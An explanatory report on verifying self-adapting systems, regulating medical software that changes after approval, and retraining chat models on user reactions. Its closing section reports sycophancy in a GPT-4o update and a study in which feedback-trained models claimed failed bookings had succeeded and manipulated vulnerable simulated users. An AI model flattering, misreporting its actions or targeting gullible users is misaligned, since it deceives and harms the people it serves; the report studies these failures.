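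Engineers can verify some of these claims before launch. Calinescu and colleagues modelled the monitor, analyser, planner and executor as four connected state machines, and used another model checker, UPPAAL, to examine every path through them. They checked the rule about stopping and nine general properties, including that the managing system never gets stuck and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes.

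Nobody can prove before launch that a configuration will yield 20 accurate measurements, because that depends on sensor rates during the mission. The engineers leave a blank for this evidence in the assurance argument, and ENTRUST fills it in after every change. ENTRUST also keeps earlier versions of the argument, so an auditor can see why the vehicle was using sensors 1 and 2 at a given moment. In systems with human supervision, an operator could also read the argument before approving a major change.

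### Tests in simulation

Calinescu and colleagues ran the vehicle for 2,100 simulated seconds with scripted faults. They also worked out what would have happened if it had kept its original configuration, using sensors 2 and 3 and travelling at 2.8 metres per second.

| Fault | ENTRUST's choice | Accurate measurements per 10 m without adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 slows | Sensors 1 and 2, 3.2 m/s | 13 |
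| Sensor 2 slows | Sensors 1 and 3, 3.1 m/s | 15 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 slow | Sensor 1 alone, 2.1 m/s | 7 |

Leaving all three sensors on would have met the measurement requirement but exceeded the energy limit. ENTRUST also briefly switched on the slow sensors from time to time to check whether they had recovered. When they had, it returned to the original configuration. Calinescu and colleagues then tested the vehicle with three to six sensors, doing 30 runs for each number of sensors with random energy figures and cost weights. ENTRUST found a suitable configuration whenever one existed, and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

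With three sensors, checking all the options took under 1.5 seconds, or less than 10 milliseconds per option. Each general property took minutes to check, but always under 12, and engineers check those only once, before launch. A second test system, a prototype for currency trading, chose between rival web services and had skipping the trade as its fallback. It had 64 options, and checking them took up to 2 seconds.

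These times grow exponentially with the size of the system. With 21 speeds, going from three sensors to six raises the number of options from 147 to 1,323. Each check also takes longer, because the combined model can have up to 7⁶ (about 118,000) states instead of 7³ (343). Calinescu and colleagues considered their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of options. Beyond that, the vehicle would often miss its 2-second deadline and stop, even though a good option existed. Their earlier work suggests a partial remedy, since storing recent results and checking likely options in advance had cut the average time for a similar vehicle more than tenfold in many scenarios.

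The tests show that the method works on faults it was designed for, in two systems its inventors built, but none of the tests used a vehicle at sea.

### What the check guarantees

When ENTRUST accepts a configuration, it guarantees that, in the current model, the expected number of accurate measurements per 10 metres is at least 20, the expected energy use is at most 120 joules, and no other listed option that meets both limits has a lower cost. Each of these guarantees depends on an assumption.

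The model has to describe the real vehicle accurately. In the published design, only a change in a sensor's measurement rate triggers a new check. ENTRUST takes the share of accurate measurements at each speed as an input and does not verify it. If algae covered sensors 1 and 2, and they still took 28 measurements per 10 metres but only half were accurate, the vehicle would collect 14 accurate measurements while its assurance case still listed 21.

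The formal requirements have to express what the owners want. The written requirement is 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres, but the formula that PRISM checks concerns the average. Suppose the sensors took exactly 28 measurements in each stretch, each with a three-in-four chance of being accurate. The average would be 21, but about a quarter of the stretches would contain fewer than 20. An owner who needs 20 in nearly every stretch would need a different formula, and the vehicle would have to travel more slowly. Calinescu and colleagues leave checking that the requirements are correct and complete to other parts of the assurance process.

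The managing software also has to work. UPPAAL checked the four state machines, but the separate program that executes them has only been tested. The University of York has published the test suite and the models, so other engineers can repeat the checks. Calinescu and colleagues rely on PRISM and UPPAAL because both have been tested and used for a long time, and they assume that the vehicle obeys its commands. The proof about stopping is also narrower than the requirement. It shows that the planner will eventually plan for zero speed once the 2 seconds have passed, but it doesn't limit how long that takes or cover the motors.

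Finally, the time between changes has to be much longer than the time a check takes. If sensor rates changed every second, the vehicle would spend much of its mission stationary.

### A valid proof about a model that is out of date

A sensor can report its own measurement rate directly. Many other quantities, such as the probability that a web service responds correctly, must be estimated from past results, and these estimates can become outdated when the service changes.

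Take an invented example. A program calls a service that succeeds with probability p. If the call fails, the program tries a backup that succeeds with probability 0.8. The overall probability of success is

p + (1 − p) × 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.2p

The requirement is 0.97, so p has to be at least 0.85. The service succeeds in 900 of its first 1,000 calls. Then it develops a fault, and only 25 of the next 50 calls succeed. The managing system pools all the results:

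p ≈ 925/1,050 = 0.881

The check gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.976, so the configuration passes. But the service now succeeds only half the time, so the true success rate is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. One request in ten fails, but the requirement allows at most three in a hundred.

The proof is valid for a service with p = 0.881, but the assurance case would receive it as new evidence for a false claim. At this rate, the pooled estimate falls below 0.85 only after about 143 calls to the faulty service. If the record had started with 100,000 good results instead of 1,000, this would take more than 14,000 calls. A longer record of reliable service therefore makes the managing system slower to detect that the service has become unreliable.

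One remedy is to discard old data, for example by using only the last 100 calls. The estimate then typically falls below 0.85 about 13 calls after the fault begins, and is around 0.70 after 50. However, a shorter record also causes false alarms. A healthy service with p = 0.9 will, by chance, have 16 or more failures in about 4% of 100-call records. It then fails the check, and the program changes services unnecessarily. A longer record reduces these false alarms but delays the detection of real faults.

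Another remedy is to replace the single estimate with an interval and require the configuration to pass at its worst end. This does not help if the old data stay in. The 95% interval for the pooled record is about 0.86 to 0.90, so even its lower end passes. The interval allows for chance in the sample, but its calculation assumes that p stayed the same throughout. For the last 50 calls alone, the interval is about 0.36 to 0.64, and the service fails. But a healthy service with 45 successes in its last 50 calls would also fail, because its interval would be about 0.82 to 0.98. At a success rate of 0.9, it would need about 140 calls to pass. A system that combines short records with intervals will therefore reject many good options, and if it has no spare ones, it will often run in its fallback.

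### Starting values from what people can observe

Before a system has any data of its own, engineers have to supply starting values. In Bayesian learning, they give a best guess and a number that states how many observations the guess is worth. Each new estimate is then a weighted average:

new estimate = (n₀ × guess + n × observed share) / (n₀ + n)

Here n₀ is the weight of the guess and n is the number of new observations. The 1,000 old calls in the example are equivalent to a guess of 0.9 with a weight of 1,000. If the weight were 200, the 50 bad calls would lower the estimate to 0.82, and the check would correctly fail.

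Experts often cannot say how likely one hidden step is to fail, but they may know how often whole missions succeed and how long they take. Gerasimou and Zhao use such figures to estimate the hidden probabilities. In one of their tests, the fruit-picking robot succeeded in 80% of missions, which took 4.584 seconds on average. If picking failures and retries are the only unknowns, both figures fit only if picking fails about 30% of the time and the robot retries after about 79% of failures. These values can also be used to calculate the average energy use, 2.755 units per mission, without measuring it. Their method produces a range of likely values instead of a single number, and in two controlled tests the averages were within 0.004 of the true figures.

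With three unknown steps and two known figures, many combinations fit equally well, so the method returns a set of candidates. A cautious engineer can use the one that predicts the highest energy use. The method runs before the system starts, so it improves the guess but does not detect later changes. Gerasimou and Zhao warn that outdated values in a model lead to wrong adaptation decisions.

### Plans that a language model writes and a checker approves

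ENTRUST can check every option because engineers have listed them all. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to plans generated by a language model.

In the main test, a simulated robot has to visit three goals in order while avoiding an obstacle that patrols the map. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The language model writes an ordered list of rules, for instance to move closer to the next goal unless the robot could slip into the obstacle's path. Before each run, PRISM calculates the worst case for every requirement on the new map. If the current list passes, the manager keeps it. Otherwise the manager tries other lists from a library, and if none passes, the language model writes a new one.

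Arya and colleagues illustrate this with a map on which the current list has a worst-case probability of 0.793 of reaching the second goal before the third. The manager rejects the list because the requirement is 0.8. No stored list passes either, so the language model writes one that reaches 0.822. The manager applies the limit strictly, but both probabilities are calculated from the PRISM model. PRISM keeps its computing error to around a billionth, whereas nobody would know the slip probability of a real floor nearly that precisely. An error of a percentage point or two in the slip probability could easily matter more than the 0.007 by which the first list fell short.

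Language models need this check because their first attempts can be unreliable. The first rule list Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote passed, on average, on only half of its random example maps. Arya and colleagues then gave the model details of each failure. One early list had a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal, when 0.7 was required. Using this feedback, which identified the rule and move responsible, the model added a condition that ruled out such moves everywhere. After several rounds of feedback and some automatic editing, its lists passed on about 90% of new maps, many of them larger than the examples. The best learned controllers without a language model passed on 77%.

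Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and writing a new one took 808. Both are acceptable before a run but too slow for a vehicle with a 2-second deadline. In a version of the game Pac-Man, no list met the limit on being caught in games longer than 20 moves, though the limit was nearly as low as any player could achieve. In 13 of 36 trials, the manager had nothing it could approve and postponed the game. Arya and colleagues can also use PRISM to calculate a plan for a single Pac-Man game. This takes longer than checking a stored list, and for the longest games the full model was too large to build.

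### When the assumptions in the requirements fail

So far the requirements have stayed fixed. Some formal requirements also include the designers' assumptions about the environment, which can turn out to be wrong during use. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) studies what to do when this happens.

One example is an arbiter, a circuit that lets two devices take turns on a shared data channel. It must eventually grant every request, never give both devices access at once, and give neither device access while the channel is locked. These requirements conflict if the channel stays locked forever, so the designers add an assumption that it is never locked. Software can then construct a controller that provably meets all the requirements.

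The proof guarantees the promises only if the assumption holds. Once somebody locks the channel, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. The controller might still behave well, but it could also give both devices access at once without contradicting the proof.

An earlier repair method deleted both the assumption and the promise to give nobody access while the channel is locked. This made the specification consistent, but the arbiter then ignored the lock. Georgescu and colleagues point out that it is better to assume only that a locked channel always becomes available again at some point. The controller can then wait and keep every original promise. They report that their method found such repairs in their case studies. But the weaker assumption can also fail, because a channel that became available once might stay locked the next time.

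This kind of repair changes the standard by which people judge the system. After the cruder repair, a monitor that checks the new specification would report full compliance even while the arbiter gave devices access to a locked channel. Krasnovsky's formula from the retry example would distinguish such a change of limit from a change of behaviour. Software that rewrites its own requirements would need to keep the originals so that operators could tell an improvement from a lowered standard.

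Even with fixed limits, a series of approved changes can take a system far from its original plan. Suppose the underwater vehicle sets out on a 10-kilometre survey with enough power for its sensors in the original configuration, which uses about 64 joules per 10 metres, leaving aside the energy for switching. When sensor 3 slows, the new configuration uses about 77. When sensor 2 slows as well, the vehicle continues with sensor 1 alone, which uses about 71 joules and takes a third more time than planned. All three figures are well under the limit of 120, so ENTRUST would record three passes. But if sensor 3 slowed at the start and sensor 2 stayed healthy, the sensors would run out of power after about 8.4 kilometres. If somebody had included a limit for the whole mission, the vehicle could have shortened its route at the first change, when the energy margin fell from 56 joules per 10 metres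 to 43.

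## Medical software permitted to change after approval

The underwater vehicle could check a new configuration in seconds because its designers had written the requirements as formulas. No formula can show whether a retrained program still recognises a diseased lung, so the program's maker has to test it on patients whose diagnoses doctors already know. A regulator usually has to accept the results before the program goes on sale.

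In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical software that keeps learning. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones, which might classify a scan as healthy in March and flag the same scan in April. The machine-learning software that the FDA had authorised until then was typically locked, and a significant change to it generally needed a new review. Under that rule, a program that learned every day would need constant reviews or have to stop learning.

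In a paper, the FDA proposed that makers describe their intended changes in advance, along with the method for making and testing them. It would review this plan together with the original device. The FDA described the plan as drawing a "region of potential changes" around the first version, and warned that it might need new legal powers to carry out the proposal fully.

### What a change control plan contains

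In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise predetermined change control plans by adding section 515C to the main US law on drugs and devices. Once the FDA has authorised a maker's plan, the maker may carry out the changes in it without a new application. FDA staff explained in a webinar on the *Final Guidance* (2025) that the section covers every kind of device and that the plans are optional.

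The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for devices with artificial intelligence in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it also explains which changes still require a new application. A plan has three parts:

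- The description of modifications lists each intended change and the performance the device should have afterwards. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

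The 2024 text adds that the maker should keep test data away from the people developing the model, and compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a version misses its pass mark because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and does not release the version. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek an injunction or seize the product. Changing the plan, for example by lowering a pass mark, usually requires a new application.

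Plans may also cover changes that software makes by itself, which the FDA calls automatic, and changes that differ from one hospital to another. The FDA says it will consider automatic changes and suggests that makers limit how far these changes can go. It also asks whether the maker could return devices to an earlier version.

### A permitted change and a forbidden one

The FDA illustrates the rules with an imaginary intensive care monitor that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the monitor detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 points.

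The maker retrains the model and tests it as the protocol prescribes. False alarms fall significantly, and the statistics rule out a sensitivity below 88%. The maker updates the instructions, tells users and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

In the forbidden case, retraining improves neither the false-alarm rate nor the sensitivity. But the maker notices that the new model can detect instability 15 minutes before it begins, and wants to sell the monitor as a device that predicts instability. The maker needs a new application for this, even though the new model seems better than the old one, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions and a doctor who hears the alarm would now be treating a patient who is still stable.

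The FDA has become stricter about changes to what a device is used for. Its 2019 paper gave the example of software that moves X-rays showing a misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. Under the software's plan, it could start alerting nurses too once it was accurate enough. In its 2024 text, the FDA requires changes to stay within the device's intended use. It also warns that it would find most changes to a device's stated indications (the conditions and patients it is for) hard to judge in advance.

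### One real update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is difficult to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised the first version together with a change control plan, which the company has since used to produce a second. IMVARIA's own study, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), compared the two versions.

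Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses age, sex and a measurement of lung capacity, and combines the two networks' results. If the lung measurement is missing, the software uses version 1 instead, as it did for 29 of the 300 test patients.

Of these 300 patients, 83 had the disease. Version 1 detected 34 of them and version 2 detected 37, which raised sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6%. Among the 217 others, false positives fell from 29 to 26. On the thin-slice scans for which the software is intended, version 2 found one more patient out of 40. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.2 points of sensitivity to a gain of 9.1, so the study does not establish that version 2 is better. The plan didn't require that. It tolerated a loss of up to 10 points against the earlier version, and separately required sensitivity above 30% and specificity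 above 80%. (Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears.)

Without those two fixed requirements, a 10-point margin would be very wide for a device that starts at 41%. Three successive losses of that size would leave it detecting about one patient in nine.

The test also reused the patients whose results had supported the authorisation of version 1. This makes the comparison fair, because both versions were tested on the same cases, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues kept those patients out of the training data. But developers who reuse a test set gradually learn what works on it, and the FDA asks makers how they will guard against this. The cases date from 2005 to 2018, so they cannot reveal a problem with a newer scanner.

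### How many devices may change, and whether any learn by themselves

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised over 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical software after its release. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 692 by 2023. Most of those 692 came before section 515C, and their makers would have needed a new application to add a plan, so devices with plans are probably a minority. An exact count would require going through the devices' public summaries, where the FDA wants makers to describe each plan. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) reports growing adoption of such plans in other countries too.

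Few if any of these devices learn continuously. *AEGIS* describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation, and Fibresolve is locked too. People changed it once, in a planned step, and then locked it again. Medicine is therefore close to aviation, where European guidance does not cover learning in use.

### A useful warning spoils the data

Developers who retrain the software in planned steps still have to choose which data to use. They could use hospital records of which patients the software flagged and what happened to them, but the software may have influenced those outcomes.

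Suppose the FDA has authorised the monitor that predicts instability. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would become unstable without treatment. The monitor flags 200 patients, including 90 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents 80% of the emergencies.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies among the 200 flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Emergencies among the 800 others | 10 | 10 |
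| Share of emergencies flagged | 90% | 64% |
| Share of flagged patients with an emergency | 45% | 9% |

The monitor has prevented 72 emergencies, but its records make it look much worse than it was when it was approved. It would fail a safety check with a pass mark of 88%. The FDA also gives observed data drift as an example of a trigger for retraining, and these figures could easily count as drift.

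Retraining would then harm patients. The new model would estimate a 9% risk for patients like the 200. If the alarm sounds only above 20%, it would stay silent for them, and their doctors would no longer treat them early. About 100 emergencies would occur in the next 1,000 patients instead of 28. The new records would show the true risk again, so another round of retraining would restore the alarm, and the cycle could repeat.

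A recorded emergency is a good proxy for a patient who needed treatment only while nobody acts on the model's warnings, because treatment can prevent the emergency. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) made this argument in *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless...*. They pointed out that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Refitting the model to new data may therefore be the wrong response.

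Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of the effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, they simulated what would have happened if doctors had acted on a model's warnings, varying how often doctors followed them and how well the treatment worked. In each case they set the warning threshold to catch 90% of the patients the model was meant to find, and measured how specificity changed.

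- When they retrained a model that predicts death once, on data it had already influenced, it lost 9% to 39% in specificity.
- When they trained the model for the first time after another model, which predicts kidney injury, was already in use, it lost 8% to 15%.
- When both models ran at the same time, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

In the second case, the damaged model had never been used on a patient. A hospital that buys its models from different companies could have this problem without any of the companies knowing. The simulations covered only yes-or-no predictions from tabular intensive-care data. The ranges are wide because nobody knows in advance how often doctors will follow a real model's advice. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when and how they use each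 model.

### Ways to repair the data

Lenert and colleagues recommended including the treatment in the model, so that it predicts what would happen to a patient with and without it. They also wanted hospitals to keep monitoring how models perform. Including the treatment helps only if somebody knows how well it works. In the example, the records show a 9% risk among treated patients. If treatment prevents 80% of emergencies, the untreated risk is

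9% / (1 − 0.8) = 45%

which is correct. If the hospital thinks that treatment prevents 70%, it gets 30%, and if it thinks 90%, it gets 90%. When doctors treat every flagged patient, the records contain no untreated patients of that kind to compare with, so the figure has to come from a trial or from records that predate the monitor.

Another approach is to silence the alarm for a few randomly chosen patients and learn from what happens to them. Silencing it for 5% of the 1,000 patients would affect about ten whom the monitor would have flagged. Four or five of them would have emergencies, most of which treatment could have prevented. Ten patients are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a larger group would mean more preventable harm. Ethics committees might accept this for a warning of uncertain value, but hardly for one that clearly saves lives.

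Fibresolve has so far been tested mostly against diagnoses that did not depend on the software. Surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7% of the test patients for laboratory analysis, and the cases predate the product. But doctors use Fibresolve before deciding on invasive tests. If it leads to fewer biopsies, future versions will have fewer independent diagnoses to learn from.

### How ten acceptable updates add up

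A series of updates can be unsafe even when the data are clean, because safety also depends on what the maker compares each version with. Most tests of an update are non-inferiority tests, which check only whether the new version is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Regulators allow a margin because no finite test can prove that two versions are exactly equal.

Suppose the intensive-care monitor starts with a sensitivity of 90% and its maker tests each version only against the previous one, with a margin of 2 points. Version 2 may fall to 88%, version 3 to 86%, and so on. After ten updates the rule permits

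90 − 10 × 2 = 70%

The original monitor missed 10 of every 100 unstable patients, and the eleventh version misses 30. The maker has followed the rule at every step, and no test compared the eleventh version with the original.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and encountered it when each new drug only had to be about as good as the last one approved. *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studied the same process in medical software. In its simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under simple approval policies that did not guarantee a limit on the error rate.

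The FDA's advice to test each update against the original version as well as the latest one limits how far small losses can add up. If the original monitor had a sensitivity of 90% and the allowed margin is 2 points, sensitivity can't acceptably fall below 88%. But if updates raise it to 95%, later ones could still lower it by 2 points at a time until it reached 88%, erasing the whole improvement.

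Section 515C also limits how far changes can accumulate from one product to the next. Many makers get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker of the new one must show equivalence to the version that existed before those changes. But once the FDA has cleared the changed device in a later application, other makers can use it as their comparison.

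### Controlling error over the whole series

A second risk comes from chance. If each test has a 5% probability of passing a version that is just outside the margin, ten such versions have a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of producing at least one wrong approval. Feng and colleagues therefore designed policies that limit errors over the whole series. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptably worse than any version approved earlier, so a maker cannot escape by comparing it with a recent weak one.

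The first policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a period. The second keeps a benchmark version, replaces it only when tests show that a new version is better, and limits the proportion of wrong decisions among all approvals and benchmark changes. Both policies have an error budget, which each test partly uses up and each successful update partly restores. When the budget is low, a new version needs stronger evidence to pass.

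Stronger evidence requires more patients and therefore more time. As a rough illustration, suppose a version has a true sensitivity of 90%, and the maker wants an 80% chance of showing that it is above 88%. With a 5% risk of error, the maker needs about 1,400 unstable patients. If it divides that 5% equally among ten updates, each test has a 0.5% risk and needs about 2,600. At 100 such patients a month, the wait grows from 14 months to 26.

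Dividing the budget equally is the crudest method, and the policies of Feng and colleagues are more efficient. In simulations, they controlled bad approvals without greatly reducing the approval of useful updates. However, their guarantees assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same, so they don't apply to a hospital that updates its software because its patients have changed. The original version may also no longer be a sensible standard for that hospital, since that version's 90% was measured on a different population.

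### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to the FDA's. It classifies most medical software that needs outside certification as high-risk. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the law. For systems that continue to learn on the market, a change does not count as substantial if the maker had already determined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

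Article 15(4) addresses the spoiled data by requiring makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. The article doesn't prescribe a method, and the simulations of Vaid and colleagues suggest that no single method would be enough. The requirement applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after sale, which arguably excludes a monitor that a company freezes and retrains once a year on hospital records, even though the retraining creates the same loop.

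These duties do not apply yet. The Act was originally due to apply them from August 2027 to high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed that date to 2 August 2028 and set 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Freezing or updating

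The main argument for freezing is that patients get the version the regulator examined. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from that version and become less safe or effective. Freezing also helps after an accident, because investigators can give the program the same input again and get the same output. Doctors who use a program every day also learn where it tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date.

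But a frozen program can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners, change their treatments or admit different kinds of patients. Regulators may not notice. *AEGIS* points out that makers don't have to report a gradual decline in accuracy, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it. Freezing a program also preserves its known faults. Both versions of Fibresolve detected only 11.8% of diseased patients whose lung capacity was still good, and monitoring will not improve that figure unless somebody changes the software.

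*Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, a report on monitoring heart safety in clinical trials, proposes freezing the model between planned versions while collecting data from its use for the next one. This approach works well with change control plans. On present evidence, it is also more convincing than continuous learning, because a test that needs 1,400 unstable patients cannot be completed for each version of a model that changes every night.

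The weak point in letting medical software change after approval is the data collected during use. For a device like Fibresolve, laboratory results can correct the software's mistakes. A monitor that prompts treatment can safely learn from patient records only if the hospital has noted which patients it flagged and what the doctors then did. Without those notes, a hospital would do better to keep the old version than to retrain it.

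## Chat and coding models retrained on their users' reactions

Companies seldom learn how a chatbot's advice turned out, so some retrain their models on how users react to it. They record whether someone pressed a thumbs-up button, accepted a suggested line of code or carried on chatting. The company then adjusts the model's weights to improve those reactions, releases the new version and collects reactions to that. A full cycle takes a few hours at one company and months at others.

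A user's reaction is a proxy for the quality of an answer, but the two can diverge widely. OpenAI found this out in April 2025, when its update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users. GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea users put to it, and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as tailoring answers to the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving the answers.

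By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the problem without retraining the model by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault arose in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

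The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in general. It is therefore uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

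### How approval can outweigh quality

Some invented numbers show how a model can tip over. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The flattering reply gains 0.3 on approval and loses 0.2 on quality, so it wins once

0.3 × (weight of approval) > 0.2 × (weight of quality)

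which means once approval's weight exceeds two thirds of quality's.

Suppose one team raises the weight of approval from 0.5 to 0.6, and another team's change reduces the effective weight of quality from 1 to 0.8.

| Version | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| More weight on approval | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Less weight on quality | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Both changes | 1.00 | 1.02 |

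Each change passes when engineers test it alone, but the two together reverse the result. OpenAI described a similar process, in which it usually tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each part of the April update had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but those tests had gaps.

The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy throughout, but the company's own retraining moved the model's behaviour away from that goal.

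### Why the tests looked good

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process. Its safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, so they were not aimed at flattery of ordinary users.

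OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. In the invented example, the flattering reply would win such a test, with approval of 0.9 against 0.6. Because user approval had helped to shape the model, a test that measured user approval could hardly be an independent check.

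The remaining check was the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. In hindsight the testers were right, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often they have had similar doubts about models that turned out fine.

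### What people reward

Ratings can mislead other developers too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Users gave better-than-average ratings to conversations that had the potential to disempower them, for instance by displacing their own judgement. According to the study, a company that trained on such ratings could reward the wrong behaviour. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

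Meta has described the biases in more detail. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 versions of a model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta retrained it repeatedly to increase engagement, meaning how many people chat and how much. The team built programs to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up, and found them unsuitable for training the model directly:

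- Users often skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- They tended to press it at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which reproduced the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of good to bad ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making pictures. The predictor could therefore score the type of conversation instead of the reply.

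Meta relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies. It used their choices to build a reward model, which predicts which reply people will prefer. The model went out of date quickly. A version trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 60.8% of live test conversations from that month's batch, but in only 50.0% to 51.3% of those from the next three batches, which is close to chance. Nie and colleagues therefore kept adding new data, and accuracy on each new batch then recovered.

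Unwanted behaviour can continue even after the reward is corrected. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in each conversation.

### An experiment with simulated users

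Experimentally retraining a chatbot on vulnerable people would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, they rated its replies, and training made highly rated behaviour more likely.

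The study covered four situations in which Williams and colleagues expected trouble:

- In therapy-like talks, users wanted support for a harmful habit and rated the model well for giving it.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool always failed, and users who could not see this disliked hearing about an error.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it.
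- In political conversations, users preferred replies that agreed with them.

Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful habits, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful actions and agreeing with extreme views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, developed similar behaviour.

Williams and colleagues repeated that test with only 2% of users rewarding harmful support, because it is unrealistic to assume that everyone in a therapy-like talk would do so. The background information about these users hinted at their character, for example that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful habits in this 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. It also targeted these users when the background information did not call them gullible.

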